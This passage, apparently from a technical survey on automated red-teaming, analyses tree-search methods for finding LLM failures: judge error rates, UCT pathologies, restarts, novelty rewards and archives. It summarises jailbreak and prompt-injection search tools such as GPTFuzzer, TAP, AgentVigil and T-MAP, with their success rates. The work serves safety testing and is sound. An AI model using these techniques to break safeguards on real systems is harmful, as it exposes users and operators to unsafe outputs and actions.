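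Maximum backup makes false alarms more harmful. A false alarm in a branch of 50 tries adds only 0.02 to the branch's average, but it permanently sets the maximum to 1. At an error rate of 2.7%, a branch without any failures has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tries, 75% in 50 and 94% in 100. In a long search, nearly every branch with many tries would end up with a maximum of 1, and the maximum would no longer help the search choose among them.

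Graded scores have a similar weakness even without outright errors. Suppose 500 test cases all deserve a score of 0.3, and the judge's scores are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 500 scores will be about 0.60 on average. With only 50 test cases it would be about 0.52, so the top score rises with the budget even though every test case deserves the same score. The winner's high score is mostly luck, and if the judge scores it again with independent noise, the result will be around 0.3.

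Jao and Lampinen report the maximum score in an audit, so their result probably has some of this upward bias. The bias matters little for their comparison of means and maxima, because both searches used the same number of turns and candidates, but it matters more for anyone who reads 0.80 as a measure of how badly the model behaves.

### How reliable recent judges are

Newer judges also raise many false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), which is about making models that process audio refuse unsafe requests, compared a language-model judge with human annotators who didn't see its verdicts. Across 500 replies, the judge missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones, but it flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 13.7%. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless text on the same subject. A search can exploit a repeated mistake like this. A judge with this error rate would raise about 68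 false alarms in the shop's 500 queries.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn tests, checked Llama Guard and a GPT judge against human labels. Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. The GPT judge had a much lower false-alarm rate but agreed less with the human labels overall.

A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. Different judges reached conflicting verdicts on the same input. A wrong refund promise is probably closer to bad financial advice than to violent text, because it sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

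An automated judge can report nearly the same total of unsafe replies as human reviewers and still disagree with them on many individual replies, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human reviewers called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. These totals are close, but they are compatible with anywhere from 14 to 286 disagreements. In the same study, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 found similar numbers of unsafe replies in most of ten languages, but in Korean the counts were 34 and 49.

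Shen and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-Max, score 208 of the intermediate steps that DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.61 and fell on the same side of the 0.7 threshold in 74.5% of cases. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had put 150 of the 208 steps below the threshold, so a judge that scored every step as low-risk would have agreed with it 72% of the time. Five safety researchers also scored 48 steps, with a correlation of 0.70 and 85.4% agreement. The step scores therefore contain information, but many individual decisions near the threshold could have gone the other way.

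### Checking the finds

The easiest check is to send a flagged prompt to the target model again and judge the new replies. Suppose the shop repeats each flagged prompt ten times and keeps those that the judge flags at least twice in the ten repeats. With the error rates from *GPTFUZZER*, a prompt that really draws a promise 30% of the time passes this check about 85% of the time. A harmless prompt passes about 3% of the time, if the judge's errors are independent. The new scores also give a fair estimate of how bad the prompt is, provided the tester leaves out the high score that got it flagged.

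Repeats cost money, because running ten for each of 14 or 15 flagged replies adds nearly 150 calls to the target model to the original 500. They also don't catch systematic mistakes by the judge. If the judge always flags a refusal followed by a sympathetic explanation, and the assistant always answers a question that way, every repeat will be wrongly flagged too.

A second judge can catch such mistakes if it doesn't share them. If it wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies, independently of the first judge, about one of the 13.5 false alarms survives. If it repeats the first judge's mistake in half of the 13.5 cases, nearly seven survive. The second judge should score only the finished results, because a search that optimizes for both judges' scores will drift towards replies that both wrongly flag.

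Shen and colleagues re-scored their trained agents with two other judges. The average rate of harmful answers after COMPASS training was 18.0% according to GPT-4o-mini, 24.9% according to Qwen3-Max and 27.8% according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges gave COMPASS the lowest rate of the methods compared, so its top ranking is fairly secure, but the rate itself depends heavily on the judge, with the highest estimate about one and a half times the lowest.

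Human review is practical when failures are rare. One of the shop's staff can read 15 flagged conversations in less than an hour and compare each with the refund policy. The review won't find failures that the judge missed, but at these error rates the judge misses only about one in seventeen. Reviewers are most useful while the search is still running, because if they find that most of the flags come from one kind of harmless reply, the tester can correct the judge's instructions before wasting the rest of the budget.

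A judge can also give high scores for reasons unrelated to the reply. The transcript of an automated test often contains the name of the behaviour under test, a label for the scenario, or the instructions to the proposer. If the judge reads "test for forbidden refunds" at the top of a conversation, it may score the topic instead of the assistant's answer. A probe trained on those scores would learn the same error, and it could also pick up the labels directly from the activations. Jao and Lampinen list five checks for such leaks. Two of them test the judge:

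- Replace the names, labels and instructions with neutral placeholders and score the conversation again. A large change means that the judge was relying on them.
- Show the judge the setup with all of the target model's replies removed. The score should be close to the minimum.

The other three test the probe:

- Train it on some scenarios and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by recognizing a scenario.
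- Train a probe on the setup alone, before the target model has replied. It should do little better than chance.
- Shuffle the behaviour labels among the scenarios and train again. A probe that still does well is using surface features of the text.

The judge in Jao and Lampinen's audits sees the name of the behaviour because it has to know what to score. Its instructions are to score the target model's actual replies and to give no credit when the proposer merely asks for the behaviour. Removing the replies directly tests whether the judge follows those instructions. The appendix that describes the checks doesn't report their results.

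## Why does the search get stuck, and what frees it?

Even with a judge that never makes a mistake, a search can spend all 500 of its calls on questions that will never draw a refund promise. There are three main reasons:

- An early success pulls nearly every visit into one lineage, meaning a starting prompt and everything derived from it.
- Every reward is zero until the first failure turns up, so the search has nothing to follow.
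- A branch that contains a failure has such a poor average that the search keeps passing it by.

A tester needs to know which of these is happening, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### One lineage takes nearly all the visits

Suppose a tester starts from two questions, one about a gift and one about store credit. Variations on the gift question always get "I'll see what I can do", which isn't a promise and scores 0.4. Variations on the store credit question get an outright promise one time in twenty and score 0 otherwise.

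If the search chooses between these lineages by UCT with an exploration constant of 1, store credit gets only about 23 of the first 500 tries unless one of them succeeds. The chance of finding a promise is then about 70%. With a constant of 0.2, store credit gets two tries and the chance is 10%. Tossing a coin between the two questions would have given store credit about 250 tries and made a promise almost certain, so here the search does worse for using the scores. The gift lineage is a local optimum, since no variation on the question scores higher. (A judge that keeps making the same mistake creates false peaks of this kind.)

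*GPTFUZZER* describes how a search that keeps all its prompts in one pool and applies UCB to the whole pool may keep returning to an early success and its descendants. The problem gets worse as the pool grows, because each successful variation joins as a new entry with no visits and therefore gets a full exploration bonus. A lineage with ten successful variations has ten such entries competing for visits, while a lineage with no successful variations still has only one entry.

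### No score to follow

While all rewards are 0, UCT spreads its visits evenly, so the search isn't stuck in one part of the tree. More exploration can't help because the search is already only exploring.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews several studies of when UCT fails. One of them, by James, Konidaris and Rosman, concluded that random rollouts are useful only to the extent that payoffs are smooth, meaning that similar positions have similar values. Payoffs may be far from smooth in a search for a refund promise, because the assistant can state the policy correctly for three turns and then break it in the fourth, with no warning in the scores.

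They also discuss *lookahead pathology*, in which searching further leads to worse moves. Nau and colleagues found it most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. Prompt search with a yes-or-no judge has many possible messages and only two scores, and neighbouring prompts may have little in common. However, a tester doesn't have to commit to a move, so failures already found stay on record even if further searching wastes money.

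Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, in a family of artificial two-player games, UCT shows the pathology if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of nodes searched. For 500 nodes, this threshold is in the thousands, far above the values used in prompt search. Their experiments suggest that the pathology also occurs more widely within this family of games.

### A good descendant behind a poor average

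The worst known case for UCT comes from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first appeared in 2007), which describes a tree with a single long path and an exit at every step. On a five-step path, the exits give rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, in that order, and only the end of the path gives 1. In a conversation, this would mean that each further question makes the assistant a little more careful, until the fifth makes it fail.

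Before the search reaches the end for the first time, the exit at every fork has a better average than the path. UCT will therefore continue along the path only if the path's exploration bonus is larger, which requires that it has had fewer visits than the exit. (If both have had the same number, the exit wins on its average.) Every visit further along the path thus has to be matched by at least one visit to the exit beside it, so the number of visits at least doubles with each level back towards the root. For a path of D steps, the search needs at least

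2^(D−1)

tries before the one that reaches the end. That is 16 for five steps and 512 for ten, which is more than the tester's whole budget. Trying each of the ten exits once and then the end would take 11.

In deep trees the delay is far worse. Coquelin and Munos argued that the number of tries grows like a stack of D − 1 nested exponentials. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in that proof for rewards between 0 and 1, which reduces the stack to about D − 3 log₂ D − 3 exponentials. This number is less than one until the tree is 16 levels deep, so for most conversations only the doubling matters.

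They also proved that with AlphaZero's selection rule, the PUCT formula, the number of tries grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(D − O(log D))), where O(log D) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of log D. The proof gives both actions the same prior, so a good prior might still help.

Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to the exploration bonus, which gives a valid upper bound only if a branch's average reward doesn't shift during the search. In a tree it does shift, so the average plus the bonus may fall below the value of the best leaf, and the search then neglects a branch it should have kept exploring.

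It's unclear how much of this applies to prompts. The tree is deliberately misleading and has fixed rewards, and it doesn't show how often real conversations are like that. Orseau and Munos also note that their bounds don't apply to a search that never revisits a finished leaf, and a prompt search normally writes a new test case in every iteration. But they add that this exception disappears when the tree is endless, as a tree of conversations is.

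The doubling argument holds as long as the right choice looks worse than its siblings at every fork. With two options per fork and a path of three steps, the search needs at least four tries, which any tester can run. With ten messages per fork, it needs at least 100 tries for three steps and 1,000 for four. So even a fairly short conversation can take too many tries to find if the messages that lead to the failure consistently look like the worst available.

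Coquelin and Munos examined three alternatives to ordinary UCT. One enlarges the bonus near the root by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. This makes the bound valid, but the search then divides its visits almost evenly near the root for a time that also grows exponentially with depth. Another applies UCB directly to complete paths. This is also safe, but the search must try every path at least once, and ten choices between two messages give 1,024 paths.

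The remaining option assumes that results within a branch don't differ too much. If no leaf below a node is more than δ worse than the best leaf there, the node's value is at most

average + δ + c,

where c allows for chance. The algorithm uses this limit or the highest limit among the node's children, whichever is lower. With an average of 0.1, δ = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the branch can't be worth more than 0.5, so the search can safely leave it for one that is known to be better. This works well if the judge's score rises gradually towards a failure. If one more message can turn a correct answer into a promise, δ has to be 1 and the limit rules out nothing.

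### Traps in chess

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied a related weakness to explain why UCT did well in Go and badly in chess. A player falls into a *level-k trap* by making a move that lets the opponent force a win in k moves. Such traps are common in chess. About 12% of grandmaster games had a shallow one 47 half-moves in.

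UCT detected level-3 traps but tended to miss those at level 5 and above. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, it rated the move into one level-5 trap at −0.066 and its top-rated move at −0.056. The estimate usually stayed wrong even when the search started inside the trap and used ten times as many nodes as an exhaustive search needed to find the win. Averaging over many harmless continuations hid the few replies that win for the opponent. UCT also searched too deep, spending nearly 70% of its iterations below level 5 when the trap was at level 5, and nearly 95% below level 7 when it was at level 7.

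A chat assistant can't set traps of this kind, because the definition requires an opponent who picks the winning reply every time.

The risk of searching too deep does carry over. A search may follow a promising conversation about gifts to its tenth turn when a dull one about store credit would have made the model fail in its second. In chess, Ramanujan and colleagues could avoid this by checking every move to a fixed depth. A tester can't list every possible message, but can try a few short continuations of each opening before allowing any long ones.

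### How GPTFuzzer spreads its visits

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) tries to keep the descendants of one prompt from dominating the search. It looks for prompts that work when combined with many different questions that the target model should refuse. The search starts with 77 human-written prompts, all attached to the root of a tree. In each iteration, it selects a prompt, has ChatGPT write a variation, and tests the variation on the target model. If the judge finds at least one success, the search adds the variation to the tree as a child of the selected prompt. Otherwise, it discards the variation.

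The selection method, MCTS-Explore, changes ordinary tree search in two ways. First, after each step down the tree, the walk stops with probability p and selects the prompt it has reached, even if that prompt already has children. Without this rule, the walk would always continue to a prompt with no children, and the search would build 77 unbranched chains, one from each starting prompt.

Early stopping makes deep prompts harder to reach. To get six levels below the root, a walk has to pass five chances to stop, each with probability p. It does so 59% of the time if p is 0.1, but only 17% of the time if p is 0.3.

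Second, MCTS-Explore lowers rewards on long paths. If a new prompt earns a positive reward, every node on the path receives

max(reward − α × path length, β),

where α is the penalty per node, the path length counts the root, and β is a floor. A reward of zero stays at zero. With an illustrative penalty of 0.1 and floor of 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 0.7 at path length 3 and 0.2 at path length 9. A lineage that keeps succeeding therefore becomes less attractive as it gets longer, which sends visits back to younger ones.

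The floor keeps the penalty from cancelling the reward for a success, but it can also hide differences between prompts. When the search tests each new prompt on 100 questions, the reward is the share of them on which it succeeded. With the same illustrative values and a path length of 3, a prompt that works on two questions and one that works on fifty would both receive 0.2. At path length 8 or more, even a prompt that works on every question receives only the floor, so the reward doesn't distinguish good deep prompts from poor ones.

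### Did it beat plain UCB?

The paper compares MCTS-Explore with three simpler ways to choose the next prompt: at random, in rotation (round-robin), and by UCB over the whole pool. The target model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and each search had 50,000 queries. The two measures are the share of the 100 questions on which the best prompt worked and the share on which at least one of the best five worked.

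| How the search chose | Best single prompt | Best five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

UCB and MCTS-Explore both did far better than the two rules that ignore rewards, so using earlier results seems to have helped. MCTS-Explore's 5-point lead over UCB is much less certain. A success rate measured on 100 questions has a sampling error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a sampling error of about 7 points if the errors are independent. The table also gives only one figure for each method, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

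The searches were also fairly short. At 100 queries per prompt, 50,000 queries are enough to test 500 new prompts, or about six and a half for each starting prompt. The search then scored its best prompts on the same 100 questions that had guided it, which favours prompts that did well by chance. If fifty prompts all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the best of them would score about 61% by chance.

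The diagrams of the search trees fit the explanation. Random choice and round-robin produced balanced trees, UCB produced a very lopsided one, and MCTS-Explore's tree was in between. But UCB came within a few points of the best result, so concentrating on a few lineages can't have hurt it much on this model. The comparison also doesn't test early stopping and the path penalty separately, so we can't tell which of them helped.

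### Better places to start

The choice of starting prompts made a larger difference, at least in short searches. For 46 of the 100 questions, none of the 77 human-written prompts had worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The experimenters ran a separate search of up to 500 queries for each of these 46 questions. They also ran searches of 50,000 queries on all 100 questions together.

| Starting prompts | Hard questions solved, out of 46 | Average queries per hard question | Best single prompt, all 100 questions | Best five prompts, all 100 questions |
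|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

For the hard questions, searches from the five best starting prompts took 22 queries on average, while searches from prompts that had never worked took 359. If the second average counts each unsuccessful search as 500 queries, the 21 successful searches in that group averaged about 190. Good starting prompts help with flat rewards because the search begins where a small change is more likely to produce the first success.

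The 22 queries don't include the 7,700 used to find the five best prompts by testing 77 prompts on 100 questions. Over the 46 hard questions, starting from the best five instead of all 77 saved about 7,100 queries, slightly fewer than the ranking used. A few more questions would make up the difference, and a tester who already has such results from an earlier round needs no extra queries for the ranking.

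In the long searches, the choice of starting prompts had no consistent effect. Starting from the 47 failures gave better results than starting from the 30 prompts that had worked, both for the best single prompt (53% against 47%) and for the best five (93% against 90%). The only obvious explanations are chance and the larger budget. All four rows use MCTS-Explore, yet their best single prompts range from 47% to 60%. This is another reason not to give much weight to MCTS-Explore's 5-point lead over UCB.

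### Starting again

The simplest way to escape a bad lineage is to restart the search. In the example with gifts and store credit, a tester could replace the search of 500 tries with five searches of 100. With an exploration constant of 1, each search would try store credit about 12 times, or nearly 60 times in total, raising the chance of finding a promise from about 70% to about 95%. With a constant of 0.2, each search would try it once, and the chance would rise from 10% to 23%. Restarts help because UCT explores most at the beginning of a search.

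Splitting the tries among restarts makes each search shallower. If each node has two children and nothing scores, a single search of 500 tries fills the first seven levels of its tree, while each of five searches of 100 tries fills only five. The five shorter searches would then miss a failure that needs seven turns, which the single search might have reached. Restarts also help much less if the proposer opens every search with the same few questions. A tester can reduce this repetition by showing the proposer the openings from earlier runs, as *VisInteract* did with existing children.

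### Rewarding what is new

A novelty reward adds a bonus within a single search for test cases unlike earlier ones. Hong and colleagues tested novelty rewards in 2024, without using a tree. They measured a new prompt's novelty by comparing its word sequences and its embedding with those of earlier prompts. Combining both measures with a bonus for randomness gave the greatest variety.

Randomness alone was much less effective than the novelty rewards, because a proposer can choose its words randomly and still return to old prompts. Raising the sampling temperature made the prompts more varied, but not as varied as the novelty rewards did. An earlier method that rewarded variety in the target model's replies could also return to old prompts, since an old prompt can produce a new reply.

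In a tree, novelty rewards would help keep one lineage from taking over, because its later members resemble its earlier ones and so would earn less. They also guide the search when every judge score is 0, although an input's novelty doesn't indicate how close it is to causing a failure.

It is difficult to choose how much weight to give novelty. Suppose a refined version of the gift question gets 0.5 from the judge and 0.1 for novelty, while an unrelated question gets 0 and 0.9. If novelty counts for half as much as the judge's score, the refined question wins 0.55 to 0.45. If both count equally, the unrelated question wins 0.9 to 0.6, and the search drops a promising line just as it starts to improve. Rewarding novelty therefore also makes the search shallower, because developing a prompt step by step means writing near-copies of it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs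 tuning and may depend on the model or the task.

In a tree search, a branch's average reward still includes novelty bonuses from earlier visits, even after the subject has become less novel. If one branch earned a large bonus for introducing store credit and another has since explored that subject thoroughly, the first still looks attractive until the search revisits it or recalculates its rewards.

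### Keeping the best case of each kind

An archive keeps different kinds of test case from competing with each other. The tester divides the possible cases into a grid, for instance by the item returned and the reason for returning it. Each cell holds the best case of its kind found so far. A new case can replace only the one in its own cell, so questions about gifts can't replace the best question about store credit, however well they score. A poor case also stays in the archive if it's the best of its kind, and may later lead to something better. Mouret and Clune introduced this method, called MAP-Elites, in 2015.

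*T-MAP* (2026) applies it to agents that can use tools such as e-mail or a file system. A failure here is a harmful action that the agent completes, not just a bad reply. The archive has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight types of harm and eight styles of prompt. The search starts with one prompt per cell and then tests 300 more. For each new prompt, it picks a random target cell and a parent prompt from a cell that has had some success. A language model works out what helped the parent and what went wrong in the target cell. The proposer uses both findings, along with a record of which tool calls have led successfully to which others.

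The main target model was GPT-5-mini. These averages cover five sets of tools with three runs each, and give the share of cells whose final prompt led to a completed harmful action:

| Method | What it uses from earlier attempts | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | Nothing | 2% |
| Repeated fresh prompts | Nothing | 11% |
| Refinement | Attempts in the same cell | 15% |
| Standard evolution | Prompts from successful cells | 22% |
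| *T-MAP* | Attempts in both cells and the record of tool calls | 55% |

The repeated fresh prompts are the closest equivalent to restarts because each is independent of the earlier ones. They did much worse than the full method, which also found many more distinct sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful action.

However, the comparison tests the use of information from other cells and from the agent's actions. It can't show whether an archive is better than a search without one, because every method in the table fills the same 64 cells. Borrowing prompts from other cells did not reliably help on its own. Standard evolution reached 33% and refinement 8% with the code-execution tools, but with the web-browsing tools standard evolution reached 2% and refinement 6%. Analyzing earlier attempts seems to have made more difference, although it requires extra language model calls for each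 prompt.

An archive spreads the budget over its cells, so it searches each one less deeply. With 300 new prompts for 64 cells, each cell gets fewer than five on average, and random selection leaves about ten cells with two or fewer. That's too few to develop a case through many small improvements, unless useful changes carry over from other cells. The grid's categories also have to match the failures. If the assistant makes bad promises only to customers who write in Spanish, a grid of items and reasons has no separate cell for Spanish messages, so they must compete with every other message in their cells.

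For the shop, 500 calls spread over 64 cells would allow about eight per cell. The tester could instead use a coarser grid, or fill the archive with the first 200 calls and then give 100 each to the three most promising cells. The second option restores some depth, but only for kinds of question that looked good after about three tries.

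## Where does the search budget go to waste?

Restarts, novelty rewards and archives divide the same 500 calls differently, but many calls may yield no new information with any of them. How many wasted calls a tester can tolerate depends on the resources each iteration uses.

### Counting the calls

Suppose an iteration adds one new turn to a conversation and then continues it for k turns as a rollout. The proposer writes k + 1 messages and the target model answers each one, so the iteration takes k + 1 calls to each model. It also takes at least one call to the judge to score the final reply, or k + 1 to score every reply. With k = 3, 50 iterations take 200 calls to the proposer, 200 to the target model and between 50 and 200 to the judge. Only 50 of the target model's 200 replies belong to new nodes, and the rest come from rollouts.

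LLaVAShield's search has k = 1 and scores every turn, because the proposer reads the latest score before writing. That makes six calls per iteration and 180 for all 30 iterations. Refusals add more calls. With three retries for each refused turn, a target model that keeps refusing can use 16 calls in one iteration without the judge scoring any reply.

Discarding rollout replies wastes search budget, because they can reveal failures just as the other replies can. If each reply had a 1% chance of containing a forbidden promise, the chance of at least one promise would be 39% in 50 replies and 87% in 200. In the algorithm that Huang, Peng and colleagues published, a rollout returns only its last score and its conversation doesn't become a node, so a tester using such a search should save every transcript. A judge that reads whole conversations can check the new turn and its rollout in one call.

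### Why the tree stays shallow

A tree with five children per node and four turns has 625 leaves, and 780 nodes in all. Each iteration adds one node, so trying every leaf once takes 780 iterations. With k = 3 that is more than 3,000 calls to the target model, far beyond the shop's budget. With 200 calls to the target model and visits spread evenly, the search gets this far:

| Rollout turns (k) | Iterations | Nodes at turn 1 | Nodes at turn 2 | Nodes at turn 3 | Nodes at turn 4 |
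|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 125 of 125 | 45 of 625 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 70 of 125 | 0 of 625 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 20 of 125 | 0 of 625 |

Informative rewards let the search go deeper in one branch, but it must still add all of a node's children before moving past that node. Reaching the fourth turn along a single path takes at least 16 iterations, 12 of which add siblings of the nodes on that path.

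### Rewordings of the same test

Many of those siblings may be the same test in different words. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied searches in which a language model solves problems step by step. On school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, most continuations from the same step had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer different answers. In a log of prompt tests, the equivalent is a node whose children have nearly identical embeddings and get nearly identical replies.

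Their remedy is to measure how much siblings differ before the search generates the next level. The measure, U, is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of siblings. If U is low, the search keeps only the best-scoring siblings and gives each fewer children. Keeping two of five siblings and giving each two children instead of five leaves 4 grandchildren instead of 25.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues justify this with a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate how uncertain the final answer still is after a step. A sufficient number is

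n ≥ (2·min(L²U, R²/4)/ε² + 2R/(3ε))·ln(2/δ),

where R is the largest possible uncertainty, ε the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it. L limits how much the remaining uncertainty can differ between steps with similar embeddings. With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 25 samples are enough if the siblings are identical, while widely differing siblings may need 210.

In twelve tests with MCTS on maths problems, the method saved between 31% and 90% of the tokens (median about 41%) and raised or lowered accuracy by at most four points. The savings could be smaller, or the losses larger, in a search for failures. The assumption behind L fails for questions like those about day thirty and day thirty-one. A tester may also be looking for the one odd case among many similar ones, whereas a maths solver needs only one correct answer.

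LLaVAShield's search checks for duplicates only after the target model has replied, so a duplicate uses as much of the search budget as a new test but adds no node. Comparing embeddings before calling the target avoids this waste. Alternatively, the tester can run the duplicate and add its result to the existing node as a second sample of the target's random reply. Game programs can skip the second run when a position's evaluation never changes. For example, the program in *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) stores position values in a *transposition table* and looks them up when positions repeat. This doesn't work for a chat assistant, because its replies vary.

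### Paying for hopeless children

If untried children get an infinite score, UCT uses part of the search budget to visit every child, even a customer message that is no longer about refunds. These off-topic children appear in the log as nodes with one visit, the lowest possible score and no descendants.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the 2023 method that served as a rival to BRT, removes some of these prompts before the target model sees them. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe rounds of four steps:

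1. The proposer writes four variations of each prompt it has kept.
2. A language model discards the variations that have strayed from the test goal.
3. The target model answers the rest, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10.
4. The search stops if a reply scores 10. Otherwise it keeps the ten best prompts for the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as beam search. TAP keeps no visit counts and never returns to a prompt it has deleted. It can send at most 340 prompts to the target model in ten rounds.

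In a test of 50 requests on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the filter in step 2, it succeeded on 72% with an average of 55.4 queries. The saving in queries is much clearer than the 12-point difference in success, which could be chance with so few requests. Mehrotra and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference in success, that off-topic prompts can take all ten places and push out the useful ones.

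However, those averages count only queries to the target model. The filter needs a call for every prompt the proposer writes, and Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 for it. Each rejected prompt saves one target call and one judge call, so the filter saves money only if

q(t + j) > f,

where q is the share of prompts it rejects, and t, j and f are the costs of a target, judge and filter call. If all three cost the same, the filter has to reject more than half the prompts. A filter at a tenth of the price only has to reject more than 5%.

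Filtering can also help when the tree is used to train a proposer. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports that removing malformed and off-topic turns was crucial against every target model in its ablation.

A search can also prune branches after trying them. *RedTWIZ* (2025) regularly deletes branches whose success rate is below a threshold. This can delete a useful branch, because one that makes the model fail 5% of the time has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 20 tries. *RedTWIZ* reduces this risk by creating a new branch if the same pattern of replies appears again.

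### Going back to a solved branch

When one branch keeps scoring high for the same forbidden promise, the search wastes its budget on a fault the tester already knows about. LLaVAShield's selection step can also end at a finished conversation. The search then scores that conversation again and passes the result up the tree, so the branch gains a visit and a reward without any new test. Marking finished nodes as closed prevents this.

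TAP has the simplest stopping rule: it ends the search at the first success. A tester who uses it gets at most one failure per goal, and gets none if the judge wrongly reports a success. Mehrotra and colleagues put their judge's false-positive rate at 13%. If every harmless reply had that chance of being misjudged, the search would stop wrongly after about eight replies on average. But against Llama-2 7B, TAP averaged 66 queries and reported success on only 4% of requests, so the judge must have made far fewer mistakes on those replies. Its errors are probably concentrated in certain kinds of reply, so a tester should confirm a failure before stopping.

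To find several different faults, the tester can close only the branch with the confirmed failure and keep searching the others, but this may miss a second fault in the closed branch.

Branches without any failures need a stopping rule too. If the model makes a bad promise in 5% of its answers to a question, 59 tries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 500 target calls, the shop could test eight questions that thoroughly. At a 1% failure rate, each question would need 299 tries for the same chance.

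### Scoring random replies again and again

Repeated runs of a test case waste model calls when they no longer affect which test case the search chooses. If two test cases have average scores of 0.5 and 0.1 after many runs, ten more runs of each will rarely change their order. In the log, the averages move slightly while the ranking stays the same. The tester can run every test case two or three times and repeat only those with the highest averages, but this will drop some that rarely make the model fail.

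A cheap judge can also screen replies so that a better one checks only those it flags. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) compared two judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 replies. Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier, agreed with the majority 91% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 94%. Suppose the cheap judge costs a twentieth as much per reply as the better one and flags 20 of 200 replies. Screening all 200 and sending those 20 to the better judge then costs as much as 30 calls to the better judge, instead of 200.

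Failures that the cheap judge misses never reach the better judge, and the cheap judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how many it misses. If 20 of 200 replies were failures, the cheap judge could miss 18 of them and still be 91% accurate.

### Rollouts that carry no information

Rollouts don't help the search choose between sibling nodes if they all return 0, or if rewards differ as much between repeated rollouts from one node as between rollouts from different siblings. A tester can check for both problems after the first 20 iterations.

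With k = 3, rollouts take three quarters of the target calls. Suppose one rollout in 50 contains a promise. Fifty rollouts then use 150 calls to find one promise on average, and have a 36% chance of finding none. Without rollouts, the search could use those 150 calls to add 150 more nodes, but it would undervalue messages that only prepare for a later failure. As Jao and Lampinen note, the search strategy and the estimate that guides it are separate choices, so a tester can drop rollouts and still use tree search.

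### AgentVigil: every prompt in one ranking

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) tests for *indirect prompt injection*, in which an AI agent reads text from an outsider, such as a customer review, and follows instructions in it instead of its user's request. Each trial takes an unusually large amount of computation, because scoring one new prompt means running the agent on many tasks, some of which take more than ten steps. *AGENTVIGIL* therefore uses UCB1 instead of UCT, to avoid using trials on a deep tree.

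AgentVigil bases its selection on MCTS, but the search never walks down the tree. It ranks all prompts in one pool by score plus exploration bonus, then picks the top one to rewrite or the top two to merge. When a new prompt joins the pool, each of its ancestors gains one visit, but their scores stay the same. The tree's only effect is to lower the bonus of prompts with many descendants. A weak prompt gets no credit for strong descendants, although the search can pick those descendants directly.

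A prompt's score is its success rate plus a weighted bonus for the fraction of tasks on which it is the first prompt to work. If a prompt works on 10 of 40 tasks, four of them new, and the weight is 1, its score is 10/40 + 4/40 = 0.35. The bonus favors prompts that work on new tasks over prompts that succeed equally often on tasks already solved.

The searches were short, with 30 new prompts on AgentDojo, a set of tests for personal assistants, and 100 on VWA-adv, a set for web agents. Success rates on the tasks used in the search were:

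| Tests and agent's model | Earlier handwritten prompts | New starting prompts | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 points gained came from better starting prompts, before any search. The search seems to have contributed more on VWA-adv, though the paper also reports 60% for the prompts selected at the end.

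There is little evidence about the selection rule itself. In the ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced both scoring and selection with a uniformly random choice, and the success rate rose much more slowly. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed. They also didn't compare UCB1 with UCT.

### TreeTeaming: a budget for each strategy

TreeTeaming uses its tree to organize strategies for testing models that read both text and images. The upper nodes are categories and the leaves are individual strategies, from which a language model builds test cases. The search tries each strategy on 50 questions drawn at random from a set of 500. It then ranks the strategies by success rate and refines the best one that

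- has a success rate above the current threshold, and
- has had fewer than two refinements so far.

If no strategy meets both conditions, the search invents a new one, up to a total of 15. The threshold is

max(0.4·(1 − N/15), 0.1),

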